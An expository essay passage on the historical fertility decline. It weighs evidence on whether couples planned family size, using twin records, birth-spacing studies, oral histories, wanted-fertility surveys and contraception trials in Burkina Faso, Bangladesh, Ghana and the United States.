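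Studies of contraception give Newson's hypothesis less support. If relatives discourage small families, women with many relatives nearby should be slower to adopt contraception. Alvergne and Stevens report the opposite in Tanzania, where women with maternal relatives were more likely to use it, and in Thailand, where users were more likely to have extended family ties. In Gambia, the presence of relatives made no difference. These results do not refute the hypothesis, because women may use contraception to space births as well as to limit them. But they suggest that relatives' influence on births varies a good deal from place to place.

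### Testing the accounts against each other

Researchers have usually tested these hypotheses one at a time, which makes it easy to find support for each. Colleran shows that several of them make the same predictions about individuals, such as that educated women will have fewer children. A behavioural ecologist can explain this by treating education as an investment that takes time and money away from having children, while a researcher in cultural evolution can explain it by the new ideas girls encounter through teachers and friends at school. A correlation between schooling and small families therefore supports both explanations.

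The anthropologist Mary Shenk compared three explanations in urban South India in *Testing Three Evolutionary Models of the Demographic Transition* (2009). She then led a larger study in rural Bangladesh, *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility decline* (Shenk, Towner and colleagues, 2013). It covered Matlab, a district where births per woman fell from 6.7 in 1966 to 2.6 in 2010. The researchers interviewed 799 women aged 20 to 64 who had been married for at least five years, according to a Phys.org report (2013).

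Naimul Haq reports for the news site SciDev.Net that the team sorted 64 variables under three explanations. The first, risk and mortality, is that parents have fewer children when fewer die. The second, economics and investment, covers schooling, paid work and the move away from farming. The third, cultural transmission, is that small families become a norm that spreads from elites to everyone else.

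Shenk and colleagues compared models of each kind with methods based on likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data actually observed. Adding variables always lets a model fit a little better, so such methods usually subtract a penalty for each one. A common score is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, L is the likelihood, and a lower score is better. If one model has ten such quantities and a log-likelihood of −1,500, it scores 3,020. A simpler model with four and a log-likelihood of −1,504 scores 3,016 and wins, although it fits slightly less well.

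The economic models clearly had the strongest support, whether Shenk and colleagues counted all births or only surviving children. They also found some support for the other two explanations, and their results suggested that several causes had reinforced one another. Shenk told Medical Xpress (2013) that few studies had compared the three explanations.

The result favours Kaplan's emphasis on investment over imitation, but the categories overlapped. The study counted schooling as economic, but one of the team, Nurul Alam, told Haq that educated women may also learn norms that favour fewer children. Cultural transmission could therefore explain part of the economic models' success. The study also compared women within one district. A new norm that reached all of them at about the same time could have lowered everyone's fertility and still explained little of why one woman had more children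 than another.

The same difficulty is even greater for mismatch, which was not one of the three explanations. A desire for sex or status that every woman in Matlab inherited cannot explain the differences between those women, however much it contributed to the fall from 6.7 births to 2.6. To test mismatch, researchers would need to compare people with the same desires in different surroundings, then separate the effect of those desires from everything else that differs between the places.

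## Whether the first small families were planned

Couples could end up with a small family because they aimed for a certain number of children or because they kept postponing the next pregnancy. Very few left a record of what they intended, so historians look for signs of intention in the dates of births and the methods couples used. For the twentieth century, they can also use interviews.

Only the birth dates go back well before the decline. They bear on an assumption in most economic models of the transition, that parents always aimed for a certain number of children and that this number fell. If that is right, parents who had six children in 1750 were planning for a target as much as parents who have two now.

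### Parents of twins

A twin birth gives parents one more child than they expected. Suppose Marie and Jean, the farming couple, want six children and their fourth birth produces twins. They now have five children, so they need one more birth instead of two. If they have no number in mind, they carry on as before and end up with one more child than they otherwise would have.

Clark, Cummins and Curtis (2020), in *Twins Support the Absence of Parity-Dependent Fertility Control in Pretransition Populations*, applied this test to family records from England, France and Québec that cover about 700,000 births. They needed a new test because the index of parity-specific control detects family limitation poorly. In simulations by the demographer Barbara Okun, it stayed close to zero even when 40 percent of couples were limiting their families. The twin test also detects couples who space their births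 to reach a target family size, because they too would have fewer later births after twins.

Parents with a target would still have some extra births after twins. Twins died more often than other children, so parents who wanted a certain number of survivors might have to replace one. And if the twins came at what was meant to be the last birth, the parents would overshoot by one. Clark and colleagues calculated that if every family had a target, a twin birth would on average add

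extra births = 2 × (1 − t/s) × (1 − f) + f

Here s is the share of single-born children who live to 14, t is the share of twins who do, and f is the fraction of births that are the last one planned. In England, s was 0.65 and t was 0.55, so 1 − t/s was 0.154. Families averaged about six births, so f was about 0.17. The result is 2 × 0.154 × 0.83 + 0.17, or 0.43 extra births, compared with 1 if families had no target.

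| Families | Expected if all had a target | Found, with 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| France, before 1789 | 0.73 | 1.02 ± 0.14 |
| Québec, before 1835 | 0.61 | 1.03 ± 0.10 |
| England, marriages of 1730–1879 | 0.43 | 0.99 ± 0.24 |
| 26 English parishes, 1538–1826 | 0.75 | 0.83 ± 0.18 |
| France, 1800–29 | 0.87 | 0.89 ± 0.24 |
| England, births of 1900–49 | 0.60 | 0.72 ± 0.20 |

In the first three groups, twins added almost exactly one birth. The Québec sample is large enough to limit the share of families aiming for a target number of children to at most about 5 percent. For France and England, the birth figures allow up to about 35 percent. Clark and colleagues lower these limits to 25 percent for France and zero for England by counting children who reached 14. The English limit is weaker evidence than it seems, because twins there added 0.70 surviving children when even families with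 no target should have gained only 0.45, and chance probably raised that estimate.

The 26 parishes are the exception, possibly because of poor records. English parents sometimes had two children of different ages baptized on the same day, which makes them look like twins. Identical twins are always the same sex, so about 70 percent of the twin pairs in these parishes should have been same-sex, but only 59 percent were. Counting ordinary siblings as twins lowers the estimate towards the figure for families with a target.

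The test cannot detect a target that couples never expected to reach. If Marie and Jean hoped for ten children but were likely to have six, having twins would not lead them to limit later births. So the result shows that targets hardly affected births, but some couples may still have had them. The result also doesn't cover small elites. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work that found signs of stopping before 1850 among the aristocrats of France, Florence and Milan and the bourgeoisie of Geneva, so some people evidently knew how to limit a family long before most did so.

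### Longer gaps in bad years

The twin test would also fail to detect birth control by couples who avoided a birth whenever bread was expensive, however many children they had. Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf (2017), in *Malthus in the Bedroom*, looked for this kind of avoidance in the same 26 parishes, using data on 15,845 families from 1540 to 1850. They estimated how the hazard of conception, the chance that a woman conceives at a given moment if she has not yet done so since her last birth, changed with real wages.

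When wages rose by one standard deviation, about a sixth of their average level, the rate at which women conceived again after a birth rose by about 10 percent. Women in these parishes waited about 21 months on average between a birth and the next conception, so the better wages would have shortened the wait by roughly two months. Wages had no detectable effect on when women had their last child. Good and bad years probably cancelled out over a marriage, so any avoidance of conception mostly changed the timing of births without making families much smaller.

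Couples may not have been deliberately avoiding births in bad years. Hungry women conceive less easily, and labourers who left home to look for work were not there to father children. Cinnirella and colleagues controlled for death rates and temperatures, which are rough signs of harvest failure, and the effect remained. They found it among poor and middling families but not rich ones, which fits hunger as well as it fits deliberate delay. The response also grew with the number of surviving children. This is better evidence of intention, although having more children to feed could also have left less food for the mother.

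Cinnirella and colleagues also concluded that couples left longer gaps between births as their number of surviving children rose, whatever the level of wages. This conflicts with the twin results because of a difference in how families are compared. Couples who conceive easily have short gaps and many children. Even if they slow down after the fourth child, their gaps may still be shorter than those of less fertile couples with one child, so a comparison between families would hide the change. Cinnirella and colleagues therefore compared each mother only with herself at other times. In this comparison, a mother's hazard of another birth when she had six or more surviving children was 6 percent of its level when she had one.

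Clark and Cummins (2019) showed in *Randomness in the Bedroom* that an effect of that size is impossible. Women in their thirties with six children were still giving birth every two or three years. If having those children had cut their chances of another birth by 94 percent, they would have given birth every month or two when they had only one child.

The error comes from the timing of births within a mother's life. Margaret Ellmers, one of the women in the records, married in 1824 at 21 and had eight children, the last when she was 42. Each time her number of children rose by one, she was at her least likely to conceive, because she had just given birth and was probably nursing. When a statistical model compares Margaret only with herself, the extra child appears to cause the pause that follows every birth.

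To check this, Clark and Cummins simulated thousands of births to women whose fertility did not depend on how many children they had. When they applied the method of Cinnirella and colleagues to these births, the results still indicated strong birth control. The estimated hazard of a birth with five surviving children was 3 to 5 percent of the hazard with one.

Comparing women by age at marriage is cleaner, because age at marriage affects how many children a woman has by age 30 but depends little on how easily she conceives. Women who married at 15 to 17 had an average of 4.3 surviving children by age 30, and those who married at 24 to 26 had 1.7, but the two groups had similar birth rates in their early thirties.

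In their reply, *Further Evidence of Within-Marriage Fertility Control in Pre-Transitional England*, Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf (2019) defended the need to allow for differences in fecundity, the physical ability to conceive. They are right about that need, but a method that detects birth control among simulated women who practise none cannot establish that real women practised it.

This criticism does not apply to the wage result, which does not rely on comparing each mother with herself. Clark and colleagues still doubt that the result reflects birth control. They argue that couples able to delay a pregnancy after a bad harvest should also have done so after twins, who were just as heavy a burden. In Québec, the gap after twins was five days shorter than after a single baby, with a standard error of nine days. Because a mother who loses a nursing baby becomes fertile again sooner, twins'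 high death rate could hide a small deliberate delay, but not a large one.

### Crude methods and low totals

When births began to fall, couples still relied mainly on the old methods of withdrawal and abstinence. Szreter, Nye and van Poppel (2003), in *Fertility and Contraception during the Demographic Transition*, drew together research on several European countries and found that couples also had sex less often and that many women resorted to abortion. Dutch doctors either kept silent about contraception or praised self-restraint, yet they were among the most successful at limiting their own families, perhaps by practising self-restraint themselves.

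A calculation for the United States shows how far such methods could go. David and Sanderson (1986), in *Rudimentary Contraceptive Methods and the American Transition to Marital Fertility Control, 1855-1915*, built the model behind Guinnane's example of a couple who cut nine births to three. It treats a marriage as a repeating cycle in which a woman waits to conceive, carries the pregnancy and then cannot conceive for some months. The number of births in M months is M divided by the average length of the cycle:

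births = M / [(1/p + 4a) / (1 − a) + 9 + 7]

The monthly chance of conceiving is p. The chance that a pregnancy ends early is a, which David and Sanderson put at 0.184, and each such loss takes up four months. The last two numbers are the nine months of a full pregnancy and seven months of infertility after a birth. Their formula for p simplifies to

p = 0.246 × [1 − (1 − n × f)³]

where n is the chance that the couple have sex on a given day and f is the chance that they do so without effective protection. The power of three reflects three fertile days in each cycle.

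If a couple have sex eight times in the 24 days a month that the model counts, n is one-third. Without contraception, f is 1, p is 0.173 and the cycle lasts 24 months, so they have ten births in twenty years. If they practise withdrawal on 92 percent of occasions, and it fails 4.7 percent of the time when they do, f is about one-eighth and p drops to 0.029. The cycle then lengthens to 58 months, and they have 4.1 births in twenty years.

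| Births in twenty years | Sex eight times a month | Sex four times a month |
|---|---|---|
| No contraception | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Withdrawal on 92 percent of occasions | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Having sex half as often reduces births only slightly for a couple who use no contraception, but by two-fifths for a couple who already practise withdrawal. Couples who combine crude methods with less frequent sex could therefore have families as small as modern ones.

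The couple in this calculation take the same care to avoid pregnancy from the wedding until the end of the wife's fertile years, however many children they have. Wanting to avoid pregnancy each month, and acting on that for twenty years, is enough to limit them to two or three children. Couples without modern contraceptives could therefore have had small families without aiming for a particular number of children.

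Some real couples did live much like this. Clelia Mosher, an American physician, questioned married women about sex and birth control between 1892 and 1920, and 44 usable questionnaires survive. Most of the women were highly educated. Those aged 25 to 34 reported having sex about four times a month, much less often than similar women reported in the 1930s and 1940s. They mentioned douching and the "safe period" more often than withdrawal, so withdrawal was not the leading method everywhere. Some doctors of the time mistakenly advised couples who relied on the safe period to avoid sex around menstruation, which left the fertile days.

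Mosher did not ask directly about abortion. About 18 percent of her respondents' pregnancies ended early, which is roughly the natural rate of miscarriage, so there is little sign of abortion among them. But Sanderson estimated that abortion could have been a significant means of birth control among white American wives born around the middle of the century, though it probably accounted for less than half of the births they prevented. A woman who ended a pregnancy avoided a birth on purpose, whether or not she had a family size in mind.

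Restraint is much harder to classify. David and Sanderson leave open whether couples had sex less often to have fewer children or because Victorian advice books recommended it for health and morals. If couples were following the advice, they did not intend the resulting reduction in births. For a couple practising withdrawal, that reduction could be as large as 1.7 births, the difference between the two figures in the bottom row of the table.

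Mosher's survey gives mixed evidence on whether couples limited sex to avoid pregnancy. On average, her respondents said the ideal frequency was lower than what they had, so some of the restraint may have been a matter of taste. But women of 45 and over reported about as much sex as women of the same age in later surveys, so couples may have stopped holding back once pregnancy was unlikely. Each age group included only a handful of women, too few to settle the question.

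### What couples remembered

Surveys as frank as Mosher's are extremely rare, so historians of Britain have turned to people's memories. In *Uncertain Aims and Tacit Negotiation*, the historian Kate Fisher (2000) used interviews about birth control between 1925 and 1950. Her interviewees described a haphazard approach, whereas studies of the fall in birth rates had mostly depicted couples making deliberate choices based on the costs and benefits of children. The interviewees had few children, but they used different methods at different times, for different reasons and with varying determination, and often hardly discussed birth control.

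Fisher's book on the subject draws on interviews with 193 elderly people, most of them working-class. According to a review in the London Review of Books, three-quarters of those from Oxford, Blackburn and South Wales had used withdrawal to limit or space births, as had almost half of those from rural Hertfordshire. Interviewees told Fisher that it "didn't do" to plan babies. Because withdrawal sometimes failed, a couple could take some care, leave the rest to chance and welcome each child as a nice surprise.

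These couples were certainly avoiding births on purpose, but whether they had a target family size depends on how strictly one defines a target. They did not want the six or ten children their mothers or grandmothers had borne, and between two and four seemed about right to them. This preference probably made them more careful after the third child than after the first. But it was something more like an upper limit, and few couples seem to have settled on a number and managed their marriage to reach it.

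Asking what "the couple" intended can also be misleading. *Courtship, birth control and sexuality in two contrasting communities in England 1930-1950* (Szreter and Fisher, 2001) draws on interviews with 74 people from working-class Blackburn and a largely middle-class part of Hertfordshire. Husbands in both places took most of the responsibility for contraception, and many wives preferred it that way. One Blackburn woman, called Vera in the paper, said she had not understood at the time why her husband withdrew. He may have had an exact number of children in mind, but she had not planned a small family.

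Szreter and Fisher also examined whether a "culture of abstinence" had kept births down. Many interviewees disapproved of sexual indulgence and spoke more readily about obstacles to sex than about their desire for it, but they meant very different things by moderation. A woman Szreter and Fisher call Mary thought that people who didn't want a family should learn to behave themselves, then said that she and her husband had sex once or twice a week, using withdrawal. Because people who praised restraint did not necessarily practise much of it, it is risky to infer behaviour from Victorian advice books.

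Szreter and Fisher recorded 241 hours of interviews. They often visited people several times, because people revealed more as they came to trust the interviewer. Men made up half the Hertfordshire sample and about a third of the Blackburn one, whereas earlier oral historians had mostly spoken to women.

Memory is still a serious problem, because most of the interviewees were born between 1905 and 1925 and were describing decisions they had made half a century or more before. A father may remember an unwelcome third pregnancy as a nice surprise because he came to love the child. Fisher also found that sexually experienced women kept up an appearance of innocence, even with their husbands, because they thought decency required it. Such a woman might well tell an interviewer that she had never planned her family, even if she had.

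The greater limitation for this question is that Fisher's interviewees mostly had their children between 1920 and 1950, decades after English births began their long fall in 1877. By then small families were ordinary. In both of the places that Szreter and Fisher studied, couples who married between the wars typically had one or two children. Someone who grows up among small families can end up having one with little thought. The first couples to break with the custom of large families may have needed a clearer intention.

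### A number in mind

The demographer Etienne van de Walle argued in a 1992 lecture that people cannot limit their families in the modern way until they think of family size as a number. According to an article in N-IUSSP, he had found in African surveys that many women could not say how many children they wanted and answered that it was up to God. He concluded that in historical Europe, too, the idea of an ideal family size appeared only shortly before births began to fall.

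This is a stronger version of Coale's first precondition. A person can know that withdrawal prevents pregnancy, and have no moral objection to it, without ever having asked how many children would be best. If van de Walle is right, most people before the decline had no target number of children, not even a large one. The twin records also suggest this.

Margaret Frye and Lauren Bachan examined survey answers from women in 32 countries between 1993 and 2011. *Pregnancy intention data completeness, quality and utility in population-based surveys* reports that the share of women who gave no number when asked how many children they wanted fell over the period, as fertility did. Women with more schooling, and those who knew about contraception or used it, were more likely to give a number.

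In some places, nearly all women now give a number when asked how many children they want. *The Flexibility of Fertility Preferences in a Context of Uncertainty* reports that only two of 1,505 young women in Balaka, Malawi, gave no number in 2009. Van de Walle's interviewees in Bamako, Mali, had found the question much harder nearly three decades earlier. Among women aged 44 to 48, according to *Unrealized fertility among women in low and middle-income countries*, 29 percent still gave no number in Chad, 25 percent in Afghanistan and 19 percent in Ethiopia. The figure was below 1 percent in India, Nepal, South Africa and several other countries.

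These figures fit van de Walle's claim, but they do not show that thinking in numbers caused births to fall. Schooling could produce both changes, since it makes people more used to answering questions with numbers and gives them reasons to have fewer children. The answers are also ambiguous. A woman who says "up to God" may have a number in mind but think it presumptuous or unlucky to name it. Another may think of a number only because an interviewer asks for one.

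People who can say how many children they want do not necessarily want few. In Chad, the women who gave a number wanted 9.1 children on average. The number people give can also change too easily to guide their behaviour for twenty years. Among the young women of Balaka, the average ideal rose from 3.2 to 3.5 children in the six years after the first interview.

Fisher's interviewees pose a problem for the strongest form of the claim. They could count and knew roughly how many children they wanted, yet most seem to have limited births without aiming for a particular number. Van de Walle could answer that they had the concept of family size, even if they made little use of it, and that without it they would not have known when to become more careful. This is plausible for couples who wanted to stop having children, but less so for those who were only avoiding the next pregnancy. A woman who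 is ill or cannot afford another baby does not need an ideal family size to know that this is a bad year to have one.

### Targets and caution during the decline

David and Sanderson used American census records to estimate how many couples were limiting births at all. Their method, cohort parity analysis, compares how many women in a group had no children, one child, two children and so on with the numbers expected without birth control. They estimated that 35 percent of native-born white couples who married in the early 1860s had prevented at least one birth, rising to 57 percent of those who married in the late 1880s and 76 percent of those who married in 1910–14.

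Over the first of those periods, slightly more than half of the fall in births came from couples who already limited their families and began to limit them more strictly. Over the second, nearly all of the fall came from more couples starting to limit their families, while the average family among all couples who limited theirs stayed at about three children. By the late 1880s, two-child families were becoming the norm among such couples in towns and cities across the country.

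The two-child norm is the best sign of target planning in the early decline. If couples had only been taking constant care, like the one in the worked case, their method would have failed more often for some than for others by chance, and family sizes would have varied widely. A concentration at two suggests that many couples had two children and then tried much harder not to have a third. However, the estimates depend on assumptions about how couples without birth control would have behaved. Okun also found in simulations that the estimation method is unreliable when only a minority are limiting births, so the early figures are the weakest.

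English twin records from 1900 to 1949 allow a rough check. Having twins added an average of 0.72 births to a family. The figure would be 1 if no family had a target size and 0.60 if every family did, so 0.72 is what we would expect if about 70 percent of families had one. The same calculation with surviving children gives 43 percent. The margins of error are enormous, running from about a fifth of families to all of them for births, and from none to nearly all for surviving children.

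Even a precise figure would not distinguish between the two kinds of planning. Parents worn out by twins might keep putting off the next pregnancy without ever having had a number in mind. They would then have fewer later births, just like parents who had reached their target. The twin test is therefore much better at ruling out target planning before the decline than at measuring it afterwards.

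On this evidence, most of the early fall in births within marriage was deliberate, though an uncertain share came from restraint that couples practised for other reasons. Almost none of it can have come from people lowering an earlier target for family size, because so few had been acting on one. Planning for a set number of children probably accounts for a substantial part of the decline in American towns. Among the British working class, at least by the 1920s, it seems to have been more common for couples to avoid pregnancy with at most a rough upper limit in mind. There is not enough evidence in these sources to put percentages on these judgements.

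Twin births and interviews are least informative about France, where the decline began. Only 41 percent of French twins born after 1789 lived to 14, so parents who wanted a set number of surviving children would have had to replace many of them. Clark and colleagues calculate that a twin birth would have left such parents with 0.87 extra births, too close to the 1 extra birth expected of parents with no target to distinguish the two groups. The first French couples to have small families also died long before researchers began interviewing people about birth control.

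## What happens to births when contraception becomes easier or harder to get

Over the past sixty years, governments and researchers have repeatedly changed people's access to birth control and recorded what happened to births. They have handed out free contraceptives, lifted bans on selling them and, in Romania, outlawed abortion. If modern contraceptives caused the fall in births since 1950, births should respond strongly to such changes. If couples had fewer children mainly because they wanted fewer, the response should be weak, because couples determined to have few children can manage with less effective methods and couples who want six have little use for more effective ones.

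### Wanted births and actual births

Pritchett (1994), in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*, argued that births respond only weakly to how easy contraception is to get. He compared the total fertility rates of developing countries with their wanted fertility, the number of children women would have if they had only the births they say they want. One way to calculate wanted fertility is to exclude, from the births women report in a survey, those that came after a woman already had as many children as she says she wants, and then calculate the total fertility rate from the rest.

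Pritchett then fitted a straight line to the two rates:

births = a + b × wanted births

The slope b shows how many more births women have in countries where they want one more child. It would be close to 1 if differences in fertility followed differences in how many children women want, and close to 0 if they depended only on how well women avoided unwanted pregnancies. He estimated b at 0.93 from 57 surveys. The line accounted for 92 percent of the variation in fertility, which is the basis of his claim that the number of children women want explains about 90 percent of the differences between countries.

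In a slightly larger sample, the fitted line put births per woman at 1.36 plus 0.89 times the number of children women wanted. It predicts 3.1 births per woman in a country where women want two children, and 6.7 where they want six. Women in both countries would have about one more child than they want, so nearly all the difference in births between the countries comes from how many children women want.

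One objection is that women adjust the number of children they say they wanted to match the number they have. A mother may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that she never wanted her fifth child. If mothers of five therefore say they wanted five, reported wanted fertility will match actual fertility whatever caused the births.

Pritchett tested in two ways whether mothers' reluctance to call a child unwanted had inflated the slope. He first repeated the analysis with a measure of wanted fertility that depends only on whether a woman wants another child, so she doesn't have to call any child she already has unwanted. The slope was 0.95, and the line still accounted for 89 percent of the variation. He also used the shares of women with two, four and six children who wanted no more. Among mothers of four, the share was 3 percent in Cameroon and 89 percent in Colombia. He used these shares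 to predict each country's wanted fertility, then reran the regression with the predictions in place of the original figures. The slope should have dropped if mothers' reluctance had inflated it, but it was 0.91.

These checks deal with mothers who say afterwards that they wanted the children they have, but wishes can also adjust to the family sizes women see around them. A woman whose neighbours all have seven children may sincerely hope for seven herself. If births then fall for a reason other than a change in wishes, the next generation may grow up hoping for fewer. The regression shows that wishes and births match, but not which changed first.

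John Bongaarts, the demographer who had devised the second measure, rejected the conclusion. In *Trends in fertility and fertility preferences in sub-Saharan Africa* (2020), he explains that women who want fewer children spend more years at risk of an unwanted pregnancy. A woman who wants two children and has them at 20 and 22 still has to avoid a third pregnancy for about 260 menstrual cycles.

Suppose couples who do nothing to avoid births have ten children. Couples who want eight and end up with nine have prevented one birth, while couples who want two and end up with three have prevented seven. So if the gap between wanted and actual births stays the same as couples want fewer children, they must be preventing far more births.

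Contraception has accounted for a growing share of the fall in births. But that doesn't show how much of the fall depended on clinics and modern methods, because Europeans had already cut their births with withdrawal and abstinence.

Pritchett had too few surveys to follow countries over time. Lam (2011) and Günther and Harttgen (2016) had many more, and tracked changes within each country. According to Vogl, wanted and actual births fell together, and the relationship was about 90 percent as strong as the one across countries, though weaker in sub-Saharan Africa. Yet Bongaarts cites Lam for a result that sounds quite different, that half of the fall in births in the developing world came from a fall in unwanted births.

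Both results can be true. For example, unwanted births might fall by one per woman in each of two countries, while wanted births fall by two in the first and not at all in the second. The average fall is then two births per woman, half of them unwanted. But the difference between the countries comes entirely from wanted births, and a regression that allows for a trend common to all countries measures only that difference. Changes in how many children women want can therefore explain why births fell further in one country than in another, while better control over births explains much of the fall they shared.

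Casterline and El-Zeini (2007) dealt with adjusted wishes more directly by comparing the births that groups of women had between two surveys with what those groups had said they wanted at the first survey. Vogl reports that wishes and births still corresponded closely, though this method found somewhat more unwanted births than the usual one.

### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

Comparisons of this kind cannot show what would happen if contraception became easier to get while people still wanted the same number of children. Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025), in *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, tested this in a randomized trial with 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso, a country where women have about five births each.

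Dupas and colleagues described the design in a working paper the year before. They chose 100 public health centres and five villages around each. At half the centres, picked at random, women received vouchers that covered the full cost of contraception for three years, including check-ups and the removal of implants. At the other half, the vouchers covered 10 percent. The women were married, aged 17 to 35, and neither pregnant nor caring for a baby under six months old. Without a voucher, an implant cost about $5 to insert and $4 to remove, in a region where half the population lived on $250 a year or less.

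About 70 percent of the women accepted a voucher, but only 17 percent of those offered free contraception ever used one, compared with 14 percent of those offered the discount. Counting contraceptives from all sources, the same share of each group, about 53 percent, used a medical method at some point in the three years. The free vouchers mostly paid for contraceptives that women would have bought anyway.

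Births hardly changed either. In the discount group, 62 percent of women gave birth during the three years. The share in the free group was 1.7 percentage points lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.1 points lower to 0.7 points higher. A fall of 4.1 points would be 6.5 percent of the discount group's figure. But about 20 percent of the women gave birth in the first nine months, too early for a voucher to have prevented it, and 4.1 points is about a tenth of the remaining 42 percent. Dupas and colleagues calculate that thirty years of free access would reduce a woman's births by at most about a third of a child.

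About 38 percent of the sample had what demographers call an unmet need for contraception, meaning they did not want a child in the next two years but were using no modern method. If the price had been stopping these women, free vouchers should have helped them most. The share who gave birth was only 1.1 percentage points lower with free vouchers, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among women who had said they could not afford contraception, the share was 2.5 points lower, also not statistically significant.

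The largest difference, 3.2 points, was among women who lived within two kilometres of a health centre. Free vouchers also seemed to raise contraceptive use in this group by about six points. However, neither result was significant once the researchers allowed for the number of groups they had tested. For women further away, the journey may have mattered more than the price.

Dupas and colleagues also tried to change people's beliefs. In some villages they staged debates about family size and contraception, or showed a film of such debates, and then held an anonymous vote and announced the result. The researchers thought villagers might privately favour smaller families but wrongly believe their neighbours did not. They told other households the true rate of child mortality. Women in the sample believed, on average, that 20 in 100 children died before age five, when the figure was about 10.

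Neither effort reduced births, with or without free contraception. But neither changed what people believed, so the trial does not show how parents would behave if they accepted that fewer children now die. Among households that received no debate, film or mortality information, free vouchers were associated with a 3.6-point fall in births. That result was significant only at the 10 percent level, and one such exception is not surprising among so many comparisons.

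A simpler explanation is that the women wanted large families. They wanted six children on average, and their husbands wanted nine. At the start of the trial, 92 percent of the women wanted another child, and 81 percent said they could not cope in old age without their children's support. Free contraception is of little use to a couple who want more children than they have. The trial is therefore much less informative about places where most women want two.

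Burkina Faso made contraception free nationwide in 2020. *Free but declining* (Offosse, Namalela and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of women recorded as using contraception at health facilities fell from about 24 percent in 2016–18 to 21 percent in 2021–24. Armed conflict had spread between those periods, and nearly a third of facilities ran out of some methods for more than three months. The decline therefore shows that removing the price is not enough to increase use, but it isn't evidence that free contraception puts people off.

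### Programmes that lowered births

In three other places, programmes that supplied contraception did reduce births. All three offered much more than supplies.

| Programme | What it offered beyond supplies | Effect on births |
|---|---|---|
| Matlab, Bangladesh, from 1977 | Regular home visits, treatment of side effects, talks with husbands and religious leaders, health care for mothers and children | 0.5 to 0.7 fewer births per woman in the long run |
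| Navrongo, Ghana, from the 1990s | Nurses posted to villages, volunteers and community meetings | Total fertility rate down by one birth in three years where nurses and volunteers worked together |
| Urban Malawi, over two years | Up to six counselling visits and free transport to a clinic | Birth rate of 5 percent instead of 9 percent |

The Matlab programme covered half of a rural district of 173,000 people, and the other half served as a comparison. Trained women visited every household every two weeks with contraceptives and advice. Bongaarts reports that contraceptive use in the programme area rose from 5 to 33 percent within two years but changed little in the comparison area. Through the 1980s, the total fertility rate was about 1.5 births per woman lower in the programme area than in the comparison area.

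The effect on completed family size was less than half as large. *Reduced fertility from better access to contraception may not improve women's health* describes a study by Barham and colleagues, who estimated that the programme prevented 0.5 to 0.7 lifetime births per woman among those of childbearing age when it began. These women had their last child at a younger age and left longer gaps between births, and the longer gaps lowered the total fertility rate for a time. Many had already had several children before the first visit, and services in the comparison area later improved.

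The programme does not seem to have worked by changing women's ideal number of children. Pritchett notes that between 1975 and 1990 the average ideal fell from 4.4 to 3.1 children in the programme area and from 4.5 to 3.2 in the comparison area. Women who received the visits were better able to have the smaller families that women in both areas had come to want. This is good evidence that easier contraception can reduce births when people already want fewer children.

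But access in Matlab meant much more than free pills. A visitor who treats side effects or persuades a disapproving husband removes obstacles that a voucher can't. *Health Transitions and the Rise of Modern Contraceptive Prevalence* adds that accounts of Matlab and Navrongo often leave out the health care that both provided for mothers and children, which may have made women more willing to use contraception.

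The Navrongo project compared communities that had resident nurses, volunteers who organized local support, both, or neither. According to *Lessons learned from scaling up a community-based health program*, the total fertility rate fell by one birth per woman in three years where nurses and volunteers worked together, and stayed at nearly 5.5 in the comparison areas. Child deaths fell by half wherever there were nurses, with or without volunteers. Births fell most clearly where there were volunteers as well as nurses, which suggests that local approval mattered along with medical care. However, Dupas and colleagues note that critics have found flaws in the methods of both the Matlab and Navrongo experiments.

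The trial in Malawi, reported in *The Effect of Improved Access to Family Planning on Postpartum Women*, was properly randomized but narrower. Its participants were 2,143 married women in urban areas who had recently given birth. Two years is too short to tell whether the women who had fewer births in that time would have smaller families or had only delayed their next child.

The difference in results between Matlab and rural Burkina Faso does not show that advice and home visits succeed where free supplies fail, because the women of Matlab also wanted fewer children, and their ideal was falling. Free vouchers might have reduced births more in Matlab, and fortnightly visits might have reduced them less in Burkina Faso. An Ethiopian study, which Dupas and colleagues also cite, is consistent with advice and visits making the difference, since it supplied contraceptives on credit without counselling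 and found no significant effect on births. The added treatments in Burkina Faso do not settle the matter, because one public meeting is a weak substitute for years of visits.

A larger-scale comparison is between Bangladesh and Pakistan, which were one country until 1971. In the late 1970s, women in both averaged about 6.8 births. Bangladesh then built a national family planning programme with home visits and broadcasts promoting small families, while Pakistan's programme remained weak. By the late 1990s, fertility was 3.4 births per woman in Bangladesh and 5.4 in Pakistan. Bongaarts thinks the programme was probably the main reason for the difference, but other changes in the two countries over those twenty years may also have affected fertility.

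### The pill in the United States

The contraceptive pill reached American women in 1960, and within five years almost a quarter of married women had used it. Births were falling at the time. The demographer Charles Westoff credited better birth control with the entire decline in births within marriage during the 1960s, but Gary Becker thought the pill had probably not been a major cause.

*U.S. Fertility Rates and Childbearing, 1800 to 2010* (Bailey and Hershbein 2015) reports that births fell more slowly between 1958 and 1965 in the 24 states where old obscenity laws restricted the sale of contraceptives. After the Supreme Court struck down the bans for married couples, births in those states dropped sharply relative to the rest of the country. Couples' wishes are unlikely to have changed only in those states at that moment. From this pattern, Martha Bailey estimated that the pill might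 account for as much as 40 percent of the fall in births within marriage between 1955 and 1965.

That estimate is of yearly birth rates, which also fall when couples only delay having children. Some women used the pill this way. Young women who could legally get it at about 18 married and had children at different ages than those who couldn't until 21, and more of them finished college.

The pill had less to do with the low average number of children. American women born in the first decade of the twentieth century had 2.3 births on average, long before the pill. Women born around 1930 had 3.3, although contraception had not become harder to get, and more recent generations have averaged about two. The pill may have ended the baby boom sooner, but couples had already shifted to small families and then back to larger ones without it.

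Family sizes did become much more alike. Of married women born around 1910, 23 percent never had a child, while others still had large families. Among women who reached childbearing age after 1960, 35 percent had exactly two children, compared with 22 percent in the previous generation. Bailey and Hershbein note that models of better contraception predict this kind of narrowing. With a reliable method, fewer couples have more children than they want, and those who want two no longer have to be so cautious beforehand that they may end up with one or none. A stronger preference for two children could also have contributed. Either way, the pattern suggests that planning for a particular number of children became more common or more successful after 1960, even though the average was not much lower than among women born half a century earlier.

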